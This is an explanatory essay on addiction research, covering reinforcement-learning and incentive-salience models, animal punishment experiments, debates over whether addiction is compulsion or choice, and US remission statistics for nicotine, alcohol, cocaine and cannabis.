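Redish suggests that working hard for a reward and choosing between rewards engage different decision systems, which value cocaine differently. A minority of rats choose cocaine, and the same rats will cross an electrified floor to get it. When Redish wrote the review, nobody knew whether these rats also fail to show blocking. An experiment on them would test the narrower claim much better than the nicotine study did.

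The formula also implies that punishment cannot stop a drug's value from rising. Suppose a first dose worth 10 comes with a shock worth −30. The first expression is 10 − 30 − 0 + 2 = −18, but the learner uses the larger number, 2, so the drug's value goes up. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* objects that animals must use a drug for a long time before they ignore the harm that comes with it, while on Redish's model such harm should make no difference even at the start.

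In that paper's alternative model, the brain values the drug separately at several levels, from the abstract choice to seek it down to detailed actions. The abstract level controls early use, and punishment quickly makes the drug's value negative there. If early use goes unpunished, a strong preference builds at the lower levels and becomes hard to dislodge. This model also allows blocking to occur with drug rewards, so it fits the cocaine result.

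People become addicted to gambling without taking any drug, which is a further difficulty for Redish's model. *Disordered gambling* points out that the model seems to imply that only drugs can be addictive, because only a drug supplies dopamine from outside.

A fault in how people learn from losses could explain both. *A neuronal mechanism underlying decision-making deficits during hyperdopaminergic states* reports that animals given cocaine or amphetamine learned more slowly from outcomes that were worse than expected, but just as fast from outcomes that were better. Suppose a bet pays 10 half the time and nothing otherwise. A learner that corrects equally in both directions will value it at about 5. If it learns from losses at a quarter of the speed, its estimate settles at about 8, where the corrections balance because a win is 2 better than expected and a loss is 8 worse but counts only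 a quarter as much. Redish and colleagues proposed something similar for gamblers in 2007. In their model, a win raises the value of the bet, but a loss doesn't lower it because the gambler decides the situation was different.

### Salt that suddenly becomes attractive

In all of these models, the pull of a cue comes from a stored value that changes only with experience. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, by Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), keeps the stored value but lets the state of the body and brain change its effect at the moment when an animal meets the cue:

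"wanting" = κr + γV(s′)

Here r is the learned value of the reward that the cue signals, and κ (kappa) depends on the animal's current state. If κ is 1, the formula gives the ordinary learned value. Hunger raises κ for food cues, and a full stomach lowers it. On this account, sensitization to a drug raises κ for drug cues without changing what the person has learned about the drug. If κ is 3, a reward with a learned value of 10 attracts the person as strongly as one with a learned value of 30 normally would.

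The most striking evidence for such a mechanism comes from *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013; this is Mike Robinson, not Terry Robinson of the incentive-sensitization theory). Whenever one metal lever came out of the wall, a salt solution three times as strong as seawater flowed through a tube into a rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall signalled sugar water, and a third signalled nothing. The 12 rats nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

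After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with a hormone and a diuretic that produce an appetite for salt, a state the rats had never been in. The next day the researchers presented the levers without salt or sugar. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the other two levers as before. Several days later, when their salt levels were normal again, they partly went back to avoiding the salt lever.

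A learner that relies only on stored values could not have done this, because every pairing had lowered the lever's value and the rats had not yet been able to learn that strong salt now tasted good. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, conclude that the rats must have remembered what the lever signalled as well as how bad it had been. They contrast model-free learning, which stores only a value, with model-based learning, which stores what leads to what and works out the value when needed. Even a model-based learner would need something beyond memory here, since the only strong salt these rats could remember was disgusting.

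The result is also relevant to the difference between "wanting" and considered desire. Mike Robinson and Berridge cite earlier studies in which rats with a new salt appetite did not perform actions that had previously produced salt until they had tasted salt again in that state. A cue's pull may therefore change before the animal's estimate of the goal's value does. The evidence is mixed, though, because in at least one other study, rats with a salt appetite pressed more on a lever that they associated with salt.

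### Is addiction like a salt appetite?

Multiplication cannot turn a negative value into a positive one, so the formula above does not explain the salt experiment. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, an unpleasant cue has a learned value of −1.3. With κ at 5, multiplication lowers the value to −6.5, making the cue more repulsive. They therefore use a second version that adds log κ to the value, giving −1.3 + 1.6 = 0.3. They choose between the two versions according to whether the cue changes from bad to good, so the model describes the reversal but does not predict when one will happen.

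The salt experiment differs from addiction in more important ways. The rats came to "like" salt as well as "want" it. Over 80% made pleased faces at the lever, and most of their reactions were positive when they later tasted the salt itself. They also needed salt, so their attraction to the lever was useful.

Dopamine's role is also uncertain. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not affect salt appetite. If the salt effect does not depend on dopamine there, we may learn little from it about a drug that sensitizes the dopamine system.

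Zhang and colleagues describe a closer test with amphetamine. Rats learned that a first cue was followed by a second and then by sugar. The researchers recorded from the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the nucleus accumbens. In untreated rats, neurons there responded most to the first cue, which signaled that sugar was coming.

Repeated large doses of amphetamine, followed by a month without the drug, shifted the response towards the second cue, which came just before the sugar. A single dose on the test day had the same effect. The shift appeared the first time the rats met the cues in the new state, before they could have learned anything new. The response to the sugar itself did not grow.

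This supports the idea that drugs can amplify a cue's pull without changing what the animal has learned. The interpretation assumes that the second cue is more "wanted", and the rats did poke their noses into the sugar dish much more often during that cue. But the reward was sugar, and the experiment does not show that people with addictions have an accurate stored estimate of what their drug is worth.

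### Drugs that change what the body needs

A simpler reading of the salt experiment is that the reward itself changes with the body's needs. Homeostatic models define an outcome's reward as how far it moves the body back towards a set point, the level the body maintains. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies this approach to salt.

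On this account, heavy drug use moves the set point. Suppose the set point for some internal level is 100, the current level is 60, and a dose raises it by 30. If discomfort grows with the square of the shortfall, the dose reduces discomfort from 1,600 to 100, a reward of 1,500. If the body then adapts to the drug and the set point moves to 150, the same dose from the same starting level reduces discomfort from 8,100 to 3,600. The reward has tripled to 4,500, but the person's discomfort after the dose (3,600) is greater than it was before the dose at the old set point (1,600).

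These models explain some drug-taking in animals well. Rats change how often they press a lever when researchers change the dose of cocaine per press. In 1999 Tsibulsky and Norman explained this pattern by assuming that rats keep the drug at a fixed level. According to Redish's review, that assumption does not explain how pressing changes when rats first get longer access to the drug, so Keramati, Gutkin and colleagues (2017) combined the fixed level with reinforcement learning. The lever that lost value when its doses shrank also fits a homeostatic model, because a smaller dose meets less of the need.

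In 2009, Dezfouli and colleagues combined this approach with Redish's original model. In their version, long-term drug use raises the baseline that the brain compares rewards with, so other rewards count for less. There is some evidence of a weaker response to rewards in addicted people. Neuroscience News' *How Cocaine Rewires Brain's Reward System* describes a study in which people with cocaine addiction had weaker prediction-error signals, mainly because their brains responded less to the rewards they received. The study compared people who were already addicted with others, so the weaker response could have come before the drug use.

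Relapse long after withdrawal is the main problem for homeostatic models and for any theory that says people take drugs to escape distress. Robinson and Berridge cite a study of cocaine users whose withdrawal was fairly mild and short, with no lasting disturbance of mood over 28 days. A defender could reply that a set point can stay shifted without causing distress the person notices. But researchers would then need a way to measure the set point that doesn't depend on whether the person relapses.

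Redish suggests that homeostatic models may describe ordinary drug use, in which an animal takes enough and stops, but that addiction works differently. That would fit the finding that most rats still take less of a drug when it becomes harder or more unpleasant to get, while a minority do not.

### Drug use as habit

In all the models so far, some estimate of value, or some need, drives the drug use. According to habit theories, drug use can continue without either. Psychologists test for habit by making an outcome worthless and watching whether the behaviour stops. In Redish's example, a rat presses a lever for cheese, and an experimenter then makes it sick after it eats cheese, so that it no longer wants any. The rat will stop pressing if it was doing so to get cheese, but will continue if the action has become a habit.

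After brief training to press a lever for food, rats usually stop pressing when they no longer want the food. After long training, they usually carry on. Several studies suggest that cocaine, amphetamine and alcohol speed up this change. In 2005 Everitt and Robbins proposed that addiction involves a shift from goal-directed action to habit. Piray and colleagues later built a model in which drugs disrupt the planning system and make habits form too quickly.

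The evidence in rats conflicts. *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation* describes a test in which rats pressed for a reward that had lost its value. Rats given saline pressed significantly less for it, but rats given cocaine did not. However, the two groups did not differ significantly when the researchers compared them directly in a phase where pressing still delivered the reward.

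*A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* describes a different test, in which one of two levers stopped affecting whether a reward came. After ten sessions, the rats with a history of cocaine had learned to press that lever less. If cocaine had simply shifted them to habit, they would be expected to keep pressing it as before.

Science in the Classroom's *How cocaine addiction can change the brain* describes a study of 72 people dependent on cocaine and 53 people with no history of drug or alcohol abuse. Participants learned to earn points towards money, and the researchers then reduced the value of some of the outcomes. The cocaine users kept responding for the devalued outcomes more than the comparison group did. This suggests that they form habits more easily, or adjust less well when circumstances change. It does not show that their cocaine use is a habit, because the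 task involved points, not cocaine.

In a 2020 critique, the psychologist Lee Hogarth argued that the evidence for habit in human addiction is weak, and that most addicted people choose drugs as a goal, particularly when they feel bad. Redish likewise points out that robbing a shop to pay for drugs is not a well-practised routine. Craving is also hard to explain as habit, because people always crave something in particular, and a habit in the technical sense doesn't involve any idea of what the action will bring. Habit may still explain parts of drug use, such as lighting a cigarette without thinking.

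### Which of these faults is pursuit of reward?

In 2008 Redish and colleagues reviewed theories of addiction and concluded that most of these faults are real possibilities. They called addiction a symptom with many possible causes and said these would need different treatments. If they are right, claim 4 could be true of some addicted people and false of others.

Homeostatic models come closest to describing someone who pursues reward. In these models, the person's brain correctly estimates how much the drug will relieve a need, and the person acts on that estimate. The drug has changed what is rewarding, but learning still works normally. The person may hate having the need, as one may hate being hungry, and still be right that the next dose will meet it.

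The learner in Redish's 2004 model chooses whatever has the highest forecast of reward, but the forecast is wrong, so it gets less reward than it could. After 68 uses in the example above, it would choose a drug worth 10 over a natural reward worth 15. Counting the extra dopamine, D, as a reward doesn't explain this choice, because adding it to the drug's ordinary reward gives only 12.

If addiction works as Zhang and colleagues propose, a person's attraction to a drug can exceed its stored value even when that value is accurate. Their behaviour then departs from their brain's best forecast of reward. Habitual drug use departs even further, since it involves no forecast of what the drug will bring.

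## What it means for drug use to be compulsive

Any of these faults could give a drug an unusually strong pull. Claim 2 is the stronger claim that this pull defeats the person's choice. According to Levy's *Addiction as a disorder of belief* (2014), people who call addiction compulsive usually mean that an irresistible desire overcomes the person's better judgment. Levy compares this idea with legal excuses for mental illness. Most legal systems excuse a defendant whose mental illness kept them from understanding what they were doing, or that it was wrong. Some also excuse defendants who understood this but could not act on their own judgment. According to Claim 2, people with addictions have a similar inability.

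### Winds and tics

For Aristotle, an act is compelled only if the person contributes nothing to it, as when a wind carries someone off. Very little drug use fits this description. An unconscious patient who is given morphine does, but someone who phones a dealer is acting to get the drug. Robinson and Berridge accept that addicted people can resist at times, cut down for a while in response to threats or rewards, and often choose when to take the drug.

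The psychologist William James quoted a drinker as saying he could not help walking past a firing cannon to reach a keg of rum. In *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, Holton and Berridge (2013) can't tell whether the quotation is real, but they reply that addicted people would go around the cannon or wait for a lull.

Habit alone doesn't explain compulsion, though some habit theorists have compared drug use to a tic. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie described telling a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid smoking. The visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking at that moment. Guthrie had lit up without noticing, but nothing suggests that he couldn't have put the cigarette out.

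Everitt and colleagues proposed that addictive habits have a "Must Do!" quality. If this quality is an intense desire for the drug, then the desire explains the compulsion and the habit adds little to the explanation. Robbins, who helped develop the theory, suggested instead that the habitual response resembles the tics of Tourette's syndrome, which probably have no motive. Robinson and Berridge doubt that anyone experiences drug seeking this way.

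Even tics don't quite fit Aristotle's description, because many people with Tourette's can hold one back for a while, with growing discomfort. In a later version of the habit theory, people take the drug mainly because they feel similar discomfort when they don't perform the habitual action. But relief from distress is a motive, so on this version drug use doesn't merely happen to a person.

### A desire that carries choice with it

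Robinson and Berridge think addiction can involve a motivational compulsion, in which excessive desire, or "wanting", biases a person's choices. On this view, a person who relapses still chooses to take the drug. A threat or a reward may outweigh the desire on one occasion but not on the next.

The craving behind compulsive drug use has been compared to the desire for food during starvation. Everyone wants food after a fast, but people who have starved for a long time may obsess over food, dream about it and find any food within reach almost impossible to resist. A similar craving can occur without starvation. People born without leptin, a hormone that signals fullness, constantly crave food even when they are obese, and their mesolimbic system reacts strongly to food cues even after a meal.

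Starvation shows how strong a desire can become, but starving people usually have good reason to eat, so their desire agrees with their judgment. People without leptin are a better comparison for addiction because they don't need the food. Hunger strikers are also useful to compare because they are starving but judge it best not to eat. Some hold out until they die, which shows that even extreme "wanting" doesn't always determine what a person does.

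Some philosophers call a desire compulsive when it conflicts with the person's judgment, however strong or weak the desire is. Gorman, in *What is the Difference Between Weakness of Will and Compulsion?*, proposes that a desire is compulsive if the person, on reflection, would give no weight to acting on it except to make it go away. By that standard, a starving person's hunger is not compulsive, because they also want the nourishment, but an urge to check the stove for a fifth time could be, even if it is easy to resist. This definition is useful for claim 3, which concerns what people value. It is less useful for claim 2, which concerns whether people can act on their judgment, because that depends on how hard the desire is to resist.

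### Resisting almost every time

Robinson and Berridge suggest that people may resist a motivational compulsion many times, but that few can resist it every time. Suppose someone in recovery faces 300 temptations in a year and has a 99% chance of resisting each one, independently of the others. The chance of resisting all of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a single slip may lead to a binge.

Real temptations are not independent. A stressful week can bring several at once, and someone who has resisted a hundred may have become better at it. The number of temptations also matters. If the same person avoided two thirds of them by staying away from certain bars and friends, the chance of getting through the year without a slip would rise to about 37%.

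The calculation shows how relapse can be common even if no single urge is irresistible. But it applies equally to weak urges. A dieter who resists 99% of urges to eat a biscuit will probably still eat one within a year, and few people would call that compulsion. It is more reasonable to call addiction compulsive if resisting 99% of urges takes far more effort than it does for the dieter, and if one failure does far more damage.

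It would still be misleading to call the desire irresistible. Pickard (2024) denies that cravings, as most of us know them, are irresistible, even when they are very strong. Holton and Berridge don't rule out irresistible desires altogether, but they find the term hard to define. It could mean that no incentive would in fact overcome the desire, or that no incentive could.

### A desire that ignores what the person knows

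Holton and Berridge place addiction between compulsion and ordinary choice. They argue that an addictive desire doesn't respond to beliefs that would normally weaken it. Someone who wants to visit St Petersburg may lose interest on deciding that Moscow would be better, but someone with an addiction may still crave a drug they have come to see as nasty, harmful and worthless. The desire also works more like an intention than like one consideration among others, because it leads to action unless the person stops it.

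They explain this by how the brain might form such desires. Imagine an animal that has to find out which foods are good for it. It could form beliefs about each food and then want the ones it believes to be good. Or it could do without the beliefs and let each sample directly strengthen or weaken its desire for that food. The strength of the desire could then follow a running average of how good the samples were. After n samples, the next one changes the average like this:

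new average = old average + (value of the new sample − old average) / (n + 1)

If nine berries had an average value of 4 and the tenth is worth 14, the average rises to 5. Holton and Berridge suggest that dopamine signals this correction to the average, and that the brain attaches it to whatever the animal is consuming. A drug that raises dopamine artificially would then strengthen the desire for the drug, whether or not the drug does the animal any good.

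This rule closely resembles learning from prediction errors, but it sets how strong a desire is rather than how much pleasure the user expects. If expected pleasure drove the drug use, learning that the drug was no longer enjoyable should lower that expectation and weaken the desire. A desire that doesn't depend on expected pleasure can't be weakened this way.

Holton and Berridge support this with experiments by Cindy Wyvell. Rats learned to press a lever for sugar and separately learned that a noise meant free sugar was coming. Wyvell then gave some of them amphetamine through a tube into the brain, which raised their dopamine. Without the noise, these rats pressed no more than rats given an inactive substance. When the noise came on, they pressed more than four times as often as before, and over 50% more than the other rats did when they heard it. The effect stopped when the noise stopped,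 and amphetamine did not increase their "liking" of the sugar.

The rats had no obvious reason to expect the sugar to be better only while a noise was playing, so the experiment is good evidence that "wanting" can rise without a rise in expected pleasure. Like the earlier animal experiments, it doesn't test whether "wanting" persists against a considered judgment.

In people, self-control can stop the desire for a drug from leading to action. We can't adjust our dopamine system at will, but Holton and Berridge point out that we may still control how it affects what we do. Similarly, we can't choose to see a stick in water as straight, but we don't have to act as if it were bent.

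Self-control takes effort and is harder under stress or fatigue. Holton and Berridge cite evidence that using it temporarily depletes it, although later attempts to replicate that effect have had mixed results. Techniques such as deciding in advance and refusing to reopen the question seem to help. People have little reason to make the effort today if they think one more dose will make no difference, or if they are sure they will give in eventually. Telling people that they have no control over their addiction could therefore reduce the control they have.

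*The Addict in Us all* develops this account but uses "override" in the opposite direction from claim 2. Considered desires don't move people automatically, so people need self-control to override "wanting" and act on those desires. The paper rejects the idea that addiction comes from generally poor self-control, because addicted people would then be short-sighted in every part of life. Robinson and Berridge also treat "wanting" as the main problem, but they think drugs may also impair judgment and self-control.

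Sometimes people don't use self-control because they don't notice the pull of the drug. This may be true of the drug users who worked for doses they believed were placebo. Holton and Berridge think such people could still control what they do, but see no need to.

Holton and Berridge's account also helps with a puzzle that Henden, Melberg and Røgeberg describe in *Addiction: Choice or Compulsion?* (2013). Compulsive behaviour seems to be imposed on people from outside, yet they carry it out deliberately. On Holton and Berridge's view, a cue triggers a desire the person didn't choose, and the person then acts on it. Henden and colleagues agree that addictive behaviour is compulsive, but attribute this to how addicted people make decisions rather than to abnormally strong desires or a loss of self-control.

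### Animals that accept punishment

Animal researchers usually define compulsion by behaviour, as continuing to take a drug despite punishment. Deroche-Gamonet, Belin and Piazza (2004), in *Evidence for addiction-like behavior in the rat*, combined this test with two others. They let rats give themselves cocaine for about three months, then measured whether the rats kept trying to get cocaine when a signal showed that none was available, how hard they would work for it, and whether they kept taking it when it came with a foot shock.

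Only a small proportion of the rats developed all three behaviours, and those rats were much more likely to relapse after withdrawal. The French science digest RTFlash gives the proportion as 17%, close to the 15% it gives for people.

That match is less impressive than it looks, because the share depends on where researchers set the cutoff. *Fluorodeoxyglucose-Positron Emission Tomography in Rats with Prolonged Cocaine Self-Administration* describes a later study in which a rat met a criterion if it scored above the 60th percentile, so about 40% of the rats met each one by definition. Eight of the 43 rats (19%) met all three. About three rats would have met all three if the behaviours were unrelated (0.4³ × 43), and about 17 if they always occurred together. The behaviours do seem to cluster in the same animals, but the test can't show how common addiction is among rats. The eight rats had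 taken about as much cocaine in total as a comparison group that met none of the criteria, so heavier use doesn't explain the difference.

In 2018 Vincent Pascoli, Christian Lüscher and colleagues ran a punishment test without any drug. Their 109 mice could press a lever to activate their own dopamine neurons with light. The researchers then paired every third stimulation with a foot shock. Somewhat more than half of the mice persisted, while the others cut back sharply. This difference was stable among 26 mice tested repeatedly over two months, with a correlation of 0.88 between early and late persistence.

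Genetic differences can't explain the split, because the mice were genetically identical, according to Medical Xpress' *Drugs of abuse* (2018). The researchers suggest that different life experiences may have changed how the animals' genes worked. The persistent mice also didn't work harder for the stimulation in general, since both groups gave up at about the same point when each stimulation required more and more presses. *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* (2026) reports the same result from a similar experiment.

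The persistent mice did have stronger connections from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in comparing the value of options, to the dorsal striatum. When the researchers strengthened these connections in mice that had stopped, those mice began pressing despite the shocks. Weakening them in persistent mice had the opposite effect. Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues (2022), in *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum*, later tested mice with cocaine. Again only a fraction persisted when they risked a shock, and those mice had stronger connections in this pathway.

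### From shocked mice to addicted people

These experiments show that the same punishment can stop one animal and not another, even when both have had the same access to the reward. They also show that stimulating dopamine neurons is enough to make some animals persist despite punishment, without a drug's other effects.

The shock experiments don't show that the persistent animals were unable to stop. In one group of 13 persistent mice, punishment reduced the rate of self-stimulation to 73% of its usual level, so the shocks still had some influence. The shocks are also mild, and the animals might stop if the shocks were stronger. Continuing despite pain also isn't enough to make a behavior compulsive, since marathon runners do so because they think the race is worth it.

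The orbitofrontal result fits Robinson and Berridge's idea that compulsion distorts choice. If that pathway helps an animal weigh a reward against a shock, strengthening it could make the reward count for more. Excessive "wanting" is less clearly the cause, because persistent mice worked no harder for the stimulation when there was no shock.

Studies of rats that are strongly drawn to reward cues also give mixed results. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (Heck, Quertemont and Anselme, 2026) cites many studies in which such rats were more vulnerable to drugs. In *Sign- and goal-tracking score does not correlate with addiction-like behavior*, these rats resisted punishment more than others but did not have higher addiction scores overall. *Pavlovian to Instrumental Transfer Responses Do Not Correlate With Addiction-Like Behavior* measured how much a cue made rats work for a reward, and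 found no link between this and addiction-like behaviour. Only seven of its 36 rats met all three criteria for addiction-like behaviour, so the study could easily have missed a link.

How the punishment test is run also matters. *Sex-Specific patterns of vulnerability to alcohol addiction-like behaviors in rats* (2026) warns that a single ten-minute session may not reveal differences between individuals, so the study added repeated sessions. Opioids are difficult to test with shocks because they dull the pain.

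The largest difference between these animals and addicted people is in judgment. A mouse feels the shock within moments of pressing the lever, while a person may lose a job or a marriage months later, or not at all. People can also think about those losses in advance, decide that the drug isn't worth it and take it anyway. Persistence under punishment can't show whether an animal is acting against such a judgment.

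### What the drug overrides

Claim 2 is false if it means that addicted people take drugs without choosing to, and there is no good evidence that their urges are literally irresistible. A weaker version is plausible for some of them. On this version, their desire for the drug doesn't fade when they decide the drug isn't worth it, and it leads them to use the drug unless they resist. They can often resist, but doing so takes effort, and they have to do it again at the next temptation.

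In this sense, the drug can override a person's decision to quit even though they choose each lapse, because the lapses together defeat the plan. Ordinary temptations can defeat plans too, so the case for calling addiction compulsive depends partly on whether addicted people respond to incentives much as everyone else does.

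## The case that addiction is a choice

Several economists, psychologists and philosophers think that addicted people respond to incentives much as everyone else does, and that addiction is therefore a kind of choice. Some describe it as part of a rational plan, and others as a mistake that ordinary ways of choosing make likely, or as an understandable response to a life that offers little else. These accounts conflict with claim 2 to different degrees.

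### Addiction as a rational plan

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) argue that even strong addictions are usually rational. They mean that the person has stable preferences, looks ahead, and follows a consistent plan to maximize lifetime utility, which is economists' measure of how well an outcome satisfies someone's preferences.

In their model, utility depends on how much of the drug the person consumes now, c, and on a stock, S, that sums up past consumption:

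rate of change of S = c − δS

Here δ is the rate at which the effects of past use wear off. For a harmful drug, a larger stock makes the person worse off, but it also increases the benefit of the next dose. After years of heavy drinking, someone may get less out of life than before but also lose more by going without a drink.

A person who looks ahead weighs the future harm of a dose against its benefit today. Past use raises both. Becker and Murphy call someone potentially addicted if the benefit rises by more than the harm, so that using more now leads to using more later. This is more likely when the person gives little weight to the future or when the effects of past use wear off quickly.

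A strong addiction can have a tipping point. Suppose the stock, S, loses half its size each year and the person's best plan is to consume 0.8S − 3. With a stock of 10, the person consumes 5 and the stock loses 5, so it stays the same size. With a stock of 11, consumption is 5.8 and the loss is 5.5, so the stock grows and drug use grows with it. With a stock of 9, consumption is 4.2 and the loss is 4.5, so the stock shrinks and drug use eventually falls to zero.

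A temporary shock can therefore have a permanent effect. A divorce or a tour of duty in Vietnam might raise someone's drug use for a while, push the stock past the tipping point, and leave the person addicted after the stress has ended. The model also explains why people often end strong addictions abruptly. If present use depends strongly enough on past and future use, the best plan is to use either a lot or nothing, and a small change in circumstances can switch the person from one to the other.

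Becker and Murphy's main test of foresight is whether people cut down before an expected price rise, as rational users should. They also argue that the response to health information refutes the view that most smokers ignore the future. Cigarette consumption per person fell by 34% in the eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking.

But total consumption can fall because addicted people quit or because fewer people start. Becker and Murphy notice the same ambiguity with alcohol, where small tax increases greatly reduce deaths from cirrhosis, either because heavy drinkers cut down or because fewer people become heavy drinkers. If the second explanation is right, the drop in deaths isn't evidence that people who are already addicted can choose to stop. Buying less at higher prices also doesn't establish that users value the drug correctly, since the simulated agents in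 Redish's model did the same while badly overvaluing it.

The theory has most trouble explaining people who say they want to quit but can't. Becker and Murphy compare them to single people who say they want to marry but can't. They argue that such people will quit once they find a way to make the long-term benefits of quitting sufficiently outweigh its short-term drawbacks, and that their failed attempts are experiments with different methods. They add that many addicted people are unhappy because of the events that led them to the drug, and would be unhappier without it.

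Becker and Murphy's theory that addicts are consistent planners may describe some people. But a consistent planner has no reason to give a bank card to a friend before payday to avoid buying drugs, because the plan already includes the best thing to do on payday. The theory's standard of rationality is also weak. It allows someone to give the future no weight, and Becker and Murphy themselves ask whether such a person should count as rational.

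### Preferences that reverse as the drug gets closer

The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains broken resolutions by how people discount delayed rewards. In Becker and Murphy's model, each extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Ainslie instead uses hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply over the first few days and more gently after that:

V = A/(1 + kD)

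A is the reward's value if received immediately, D is the delay, and k measures how impatient the person is. In *Addiction and Choice*, Heyman (2013) counts this among the laws of choice that experiments have established in several species.

Suppose someone can either take a drug on Friday night, worth 40 at that time, or abstain and feel well on Monday, worth 100 at that time. If k is 1 per day, then ten days before that Friday the drug is worth 40/11 = 3.6 and feeling well is worth 100/14 = 7.1, so the person resolves to abstain. On Thursday night both are worth 20. On Friday night the drug is worth 40 and feeling well is worth only 100/4 = 25, so the person takes the drug. The following week, the person may again prefer to abstain next time.

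If each day of delay instead reduced value by 30%, Monday would be worth 34 on Friday night (100 × 0.7³), and the drug would win. But it would also have won ten days earlier, because ten more days of delay would have reduced both values by the same proportion. This person would be impatient but would never have resolved to abstain.

Hyperbolic discounting can explain why someone sincerely resolves to quit and then chooses the drug, without assuming an abnormal desire. It also explains why someone would give another person their bank card in advance to make the drug harder to buy.

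Ainslie argues that people can protect their resolutions by treating each choice as a precedent. If the person in the example believes that Friday's choice will also settle the next eight Fridays, all nine choices count together. The nine drug nights are then worth about 54.4 and the nine healthy Mondays about 55.1, so the person prefers to abstain. If the person thinks that this one time won't matter, they weigh Friday alone and prefer the drug again. This would help explain Holton and Berridge's point that people make little effort to resist if they think one more dose makes no difference.

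There is some evidence that discounting matters in addiction. In a study by Kirby and colleagues that Heyman cites, heroin users discounted delayed rewards more steeply than people who did not use drugs. This doesn't show whether steep discounting leads to heroin use or results from it. Steep discounting should also make someone short-sighted about everything, but some people who can't keep away from one drug manage the rest of their lives carefully. And cues often set off cravings when the drug is no closer than it was a minute ago.

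### Good choices that add up to a bad life

Heyman, a psychologist at Boston College, explains addiction as melioration, in which people choose what is best one decision at a time and overlook how each decision changes the value of later ones. He holds that addiction is neither compulsive nor rational.

Suppose an ordinary day is worth 8 points and a day on the drug is worth 10. Each day of drug use in the past ten days makes today worth half a point less, whether or not the person uses the drug today, because health, work and friendships suffer. Using the drug is therefore always worth 2 points more that day than not using it. But someone who chooses the better option each day will use the drug every day and end up with the worst result, days worth 5 points, while someone who never uses it has days worth 8.

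Heyman and Herrnstein arranged rewards so that choosing by melioration would earn as little as possible, and their subjects moved towards that way of choosing even as their earnings fell. In a later experiment by Heyman and Dunn, current and former heavy drug users were more likely to choose this way than people with no history of addiction.

Under melioration, someone can prefer the drug every day and regret only the overall result. Their preferences don't have to reverse as the drug gets closer. To quit, the person has to compare whole ways of living instead of single days. Heyman thinks people make this comparison when they stop because they want their children's respect or fear going to prison.

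Heyman's account explains well how people drift into addiction, but it is less convincing for people who have already compared life with the drug to life without it. The interviewee who always wanted to quit had evidently made that comparison. If that person still chose one dose at a time, Heyman needs to explain why the comparison didn't determine the choice. One explanation would be Holton and Berridge's proposal that the desire for the drug doesn't respond to what the person believes.

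### What the drug is worth to the person

The philosopher Hanna Pickard starts from the fact that most drug use is ordinary and makes sense, because drugs relieve pain, boredom and misery and bring pleasure and company. She then asks why some people continue when the consequences become severe. In *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?*, Pickard (2026) argues that no single answer fits everyone. Some people use drugs to cope with suffering, and others to harm themselves or even to die. Some are in denial about the damage, some have come to see themselves as addicts, and some struggle with cravings. Pickard accepts that brain pathology may be the main cause in some cases.

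Pickard defines addiction as drug use that persists despite severe costs and "counts profoundly against a person's own good". What counts as a cost depends partly on the person. *Addiction is puzzling. Scientists are trying to understand why* (2026), an excerpt from the book, discusses the Rolling Stones guitarist Keith Richards, who used several drugs daily and was at times physically dependent on heroin. Richards said he never had a problem with drugs, only with the police. He thought drugs enhanced his work and his relationships, and he could afford pure drugs and good doctors. If he was right that the benefits outweighed the costs, he was dependent but not addicted in Pickard's sense. The same heroin habit could ruin someone with less money or different values.

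In the Overthink podcast interview *Addiction with Hanna Pickard*, Pickard also says that addicted people use drugs voluntarily. She means that their drug use is flexible and directed at goals, unlike a habit triggered by a stimulus. Her main evidence is that people and animals tend to take meaningful alternatives to drugs when they have them.

Voluntary behaviour in this sense is compatible with motivational compulsion, since Robinson and Berridge also think that addicted people seek drugs flexibly.

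Pickard began to doubt that addiction is a brain disease while working in a clinic for people with personality disorders. Patients who wanted to stop using drugs signed a contract and agreed to phone other members of their group when they were struggling. The other members wrote messages of support on the contract. This helped many of the patients. Pickard reasoned that a piece of paper could not cure a brain disease that compels people to use drugs. That does not show that addiction isn't a disease, because a contract might help someone resist an abnormal desire without removing it.

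Pickard's account is harder to test than the others because it allows so many causes. But it implies that addicted people need different kinds of help, as Redish and colleagues also concluded. Someone who drinks to dull grief may need quite different help from someone who craves a drink whenever they pass a bar.

### How many people become addicted, and how many stop

The most common evidence for choice accounts is that most addicted people eventually stop. The best figures come from a 2001–2002 US survey of about 43,000 adults. Researchers asked whether people had ever met the DSM's earlier criteria for dependence, and when their symptoms began and ended.

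Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues used the survey in 2011 to estimate how many users become dependent and how many dependent users recover. Drug Policy Facts reproduces the dependence figures, and Heyman (2013), in *Quitting Drugs*, analysed the recovery data further. The table combines both sets of estimates. Remission here means going at least a year with too few symptoms for the diagnosis.

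| Drug | Users who ever become dependent | Years until half have remitted | In remission 10 years after dependence began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 67.5% | 30 | 20% |
| Alcohol | 22.7% | 16 | 40% |
| Cocaine | 20.9% | 4 | 79% |
| Cannabis | 8.9% | 6 | 69% |

People recover from dependence on the two illegal drugs much faster than from dependence on the two legal ones. If the strength of a drug's effect on the brain determined how long people stayed addicted, cocaine addiction should last much longer than it does. Legal and practical consequences plausibly explain part of the difference. A cocaine user can quickly lose a job or be arrested, whereas a smoker may have little reason to quit for decades.

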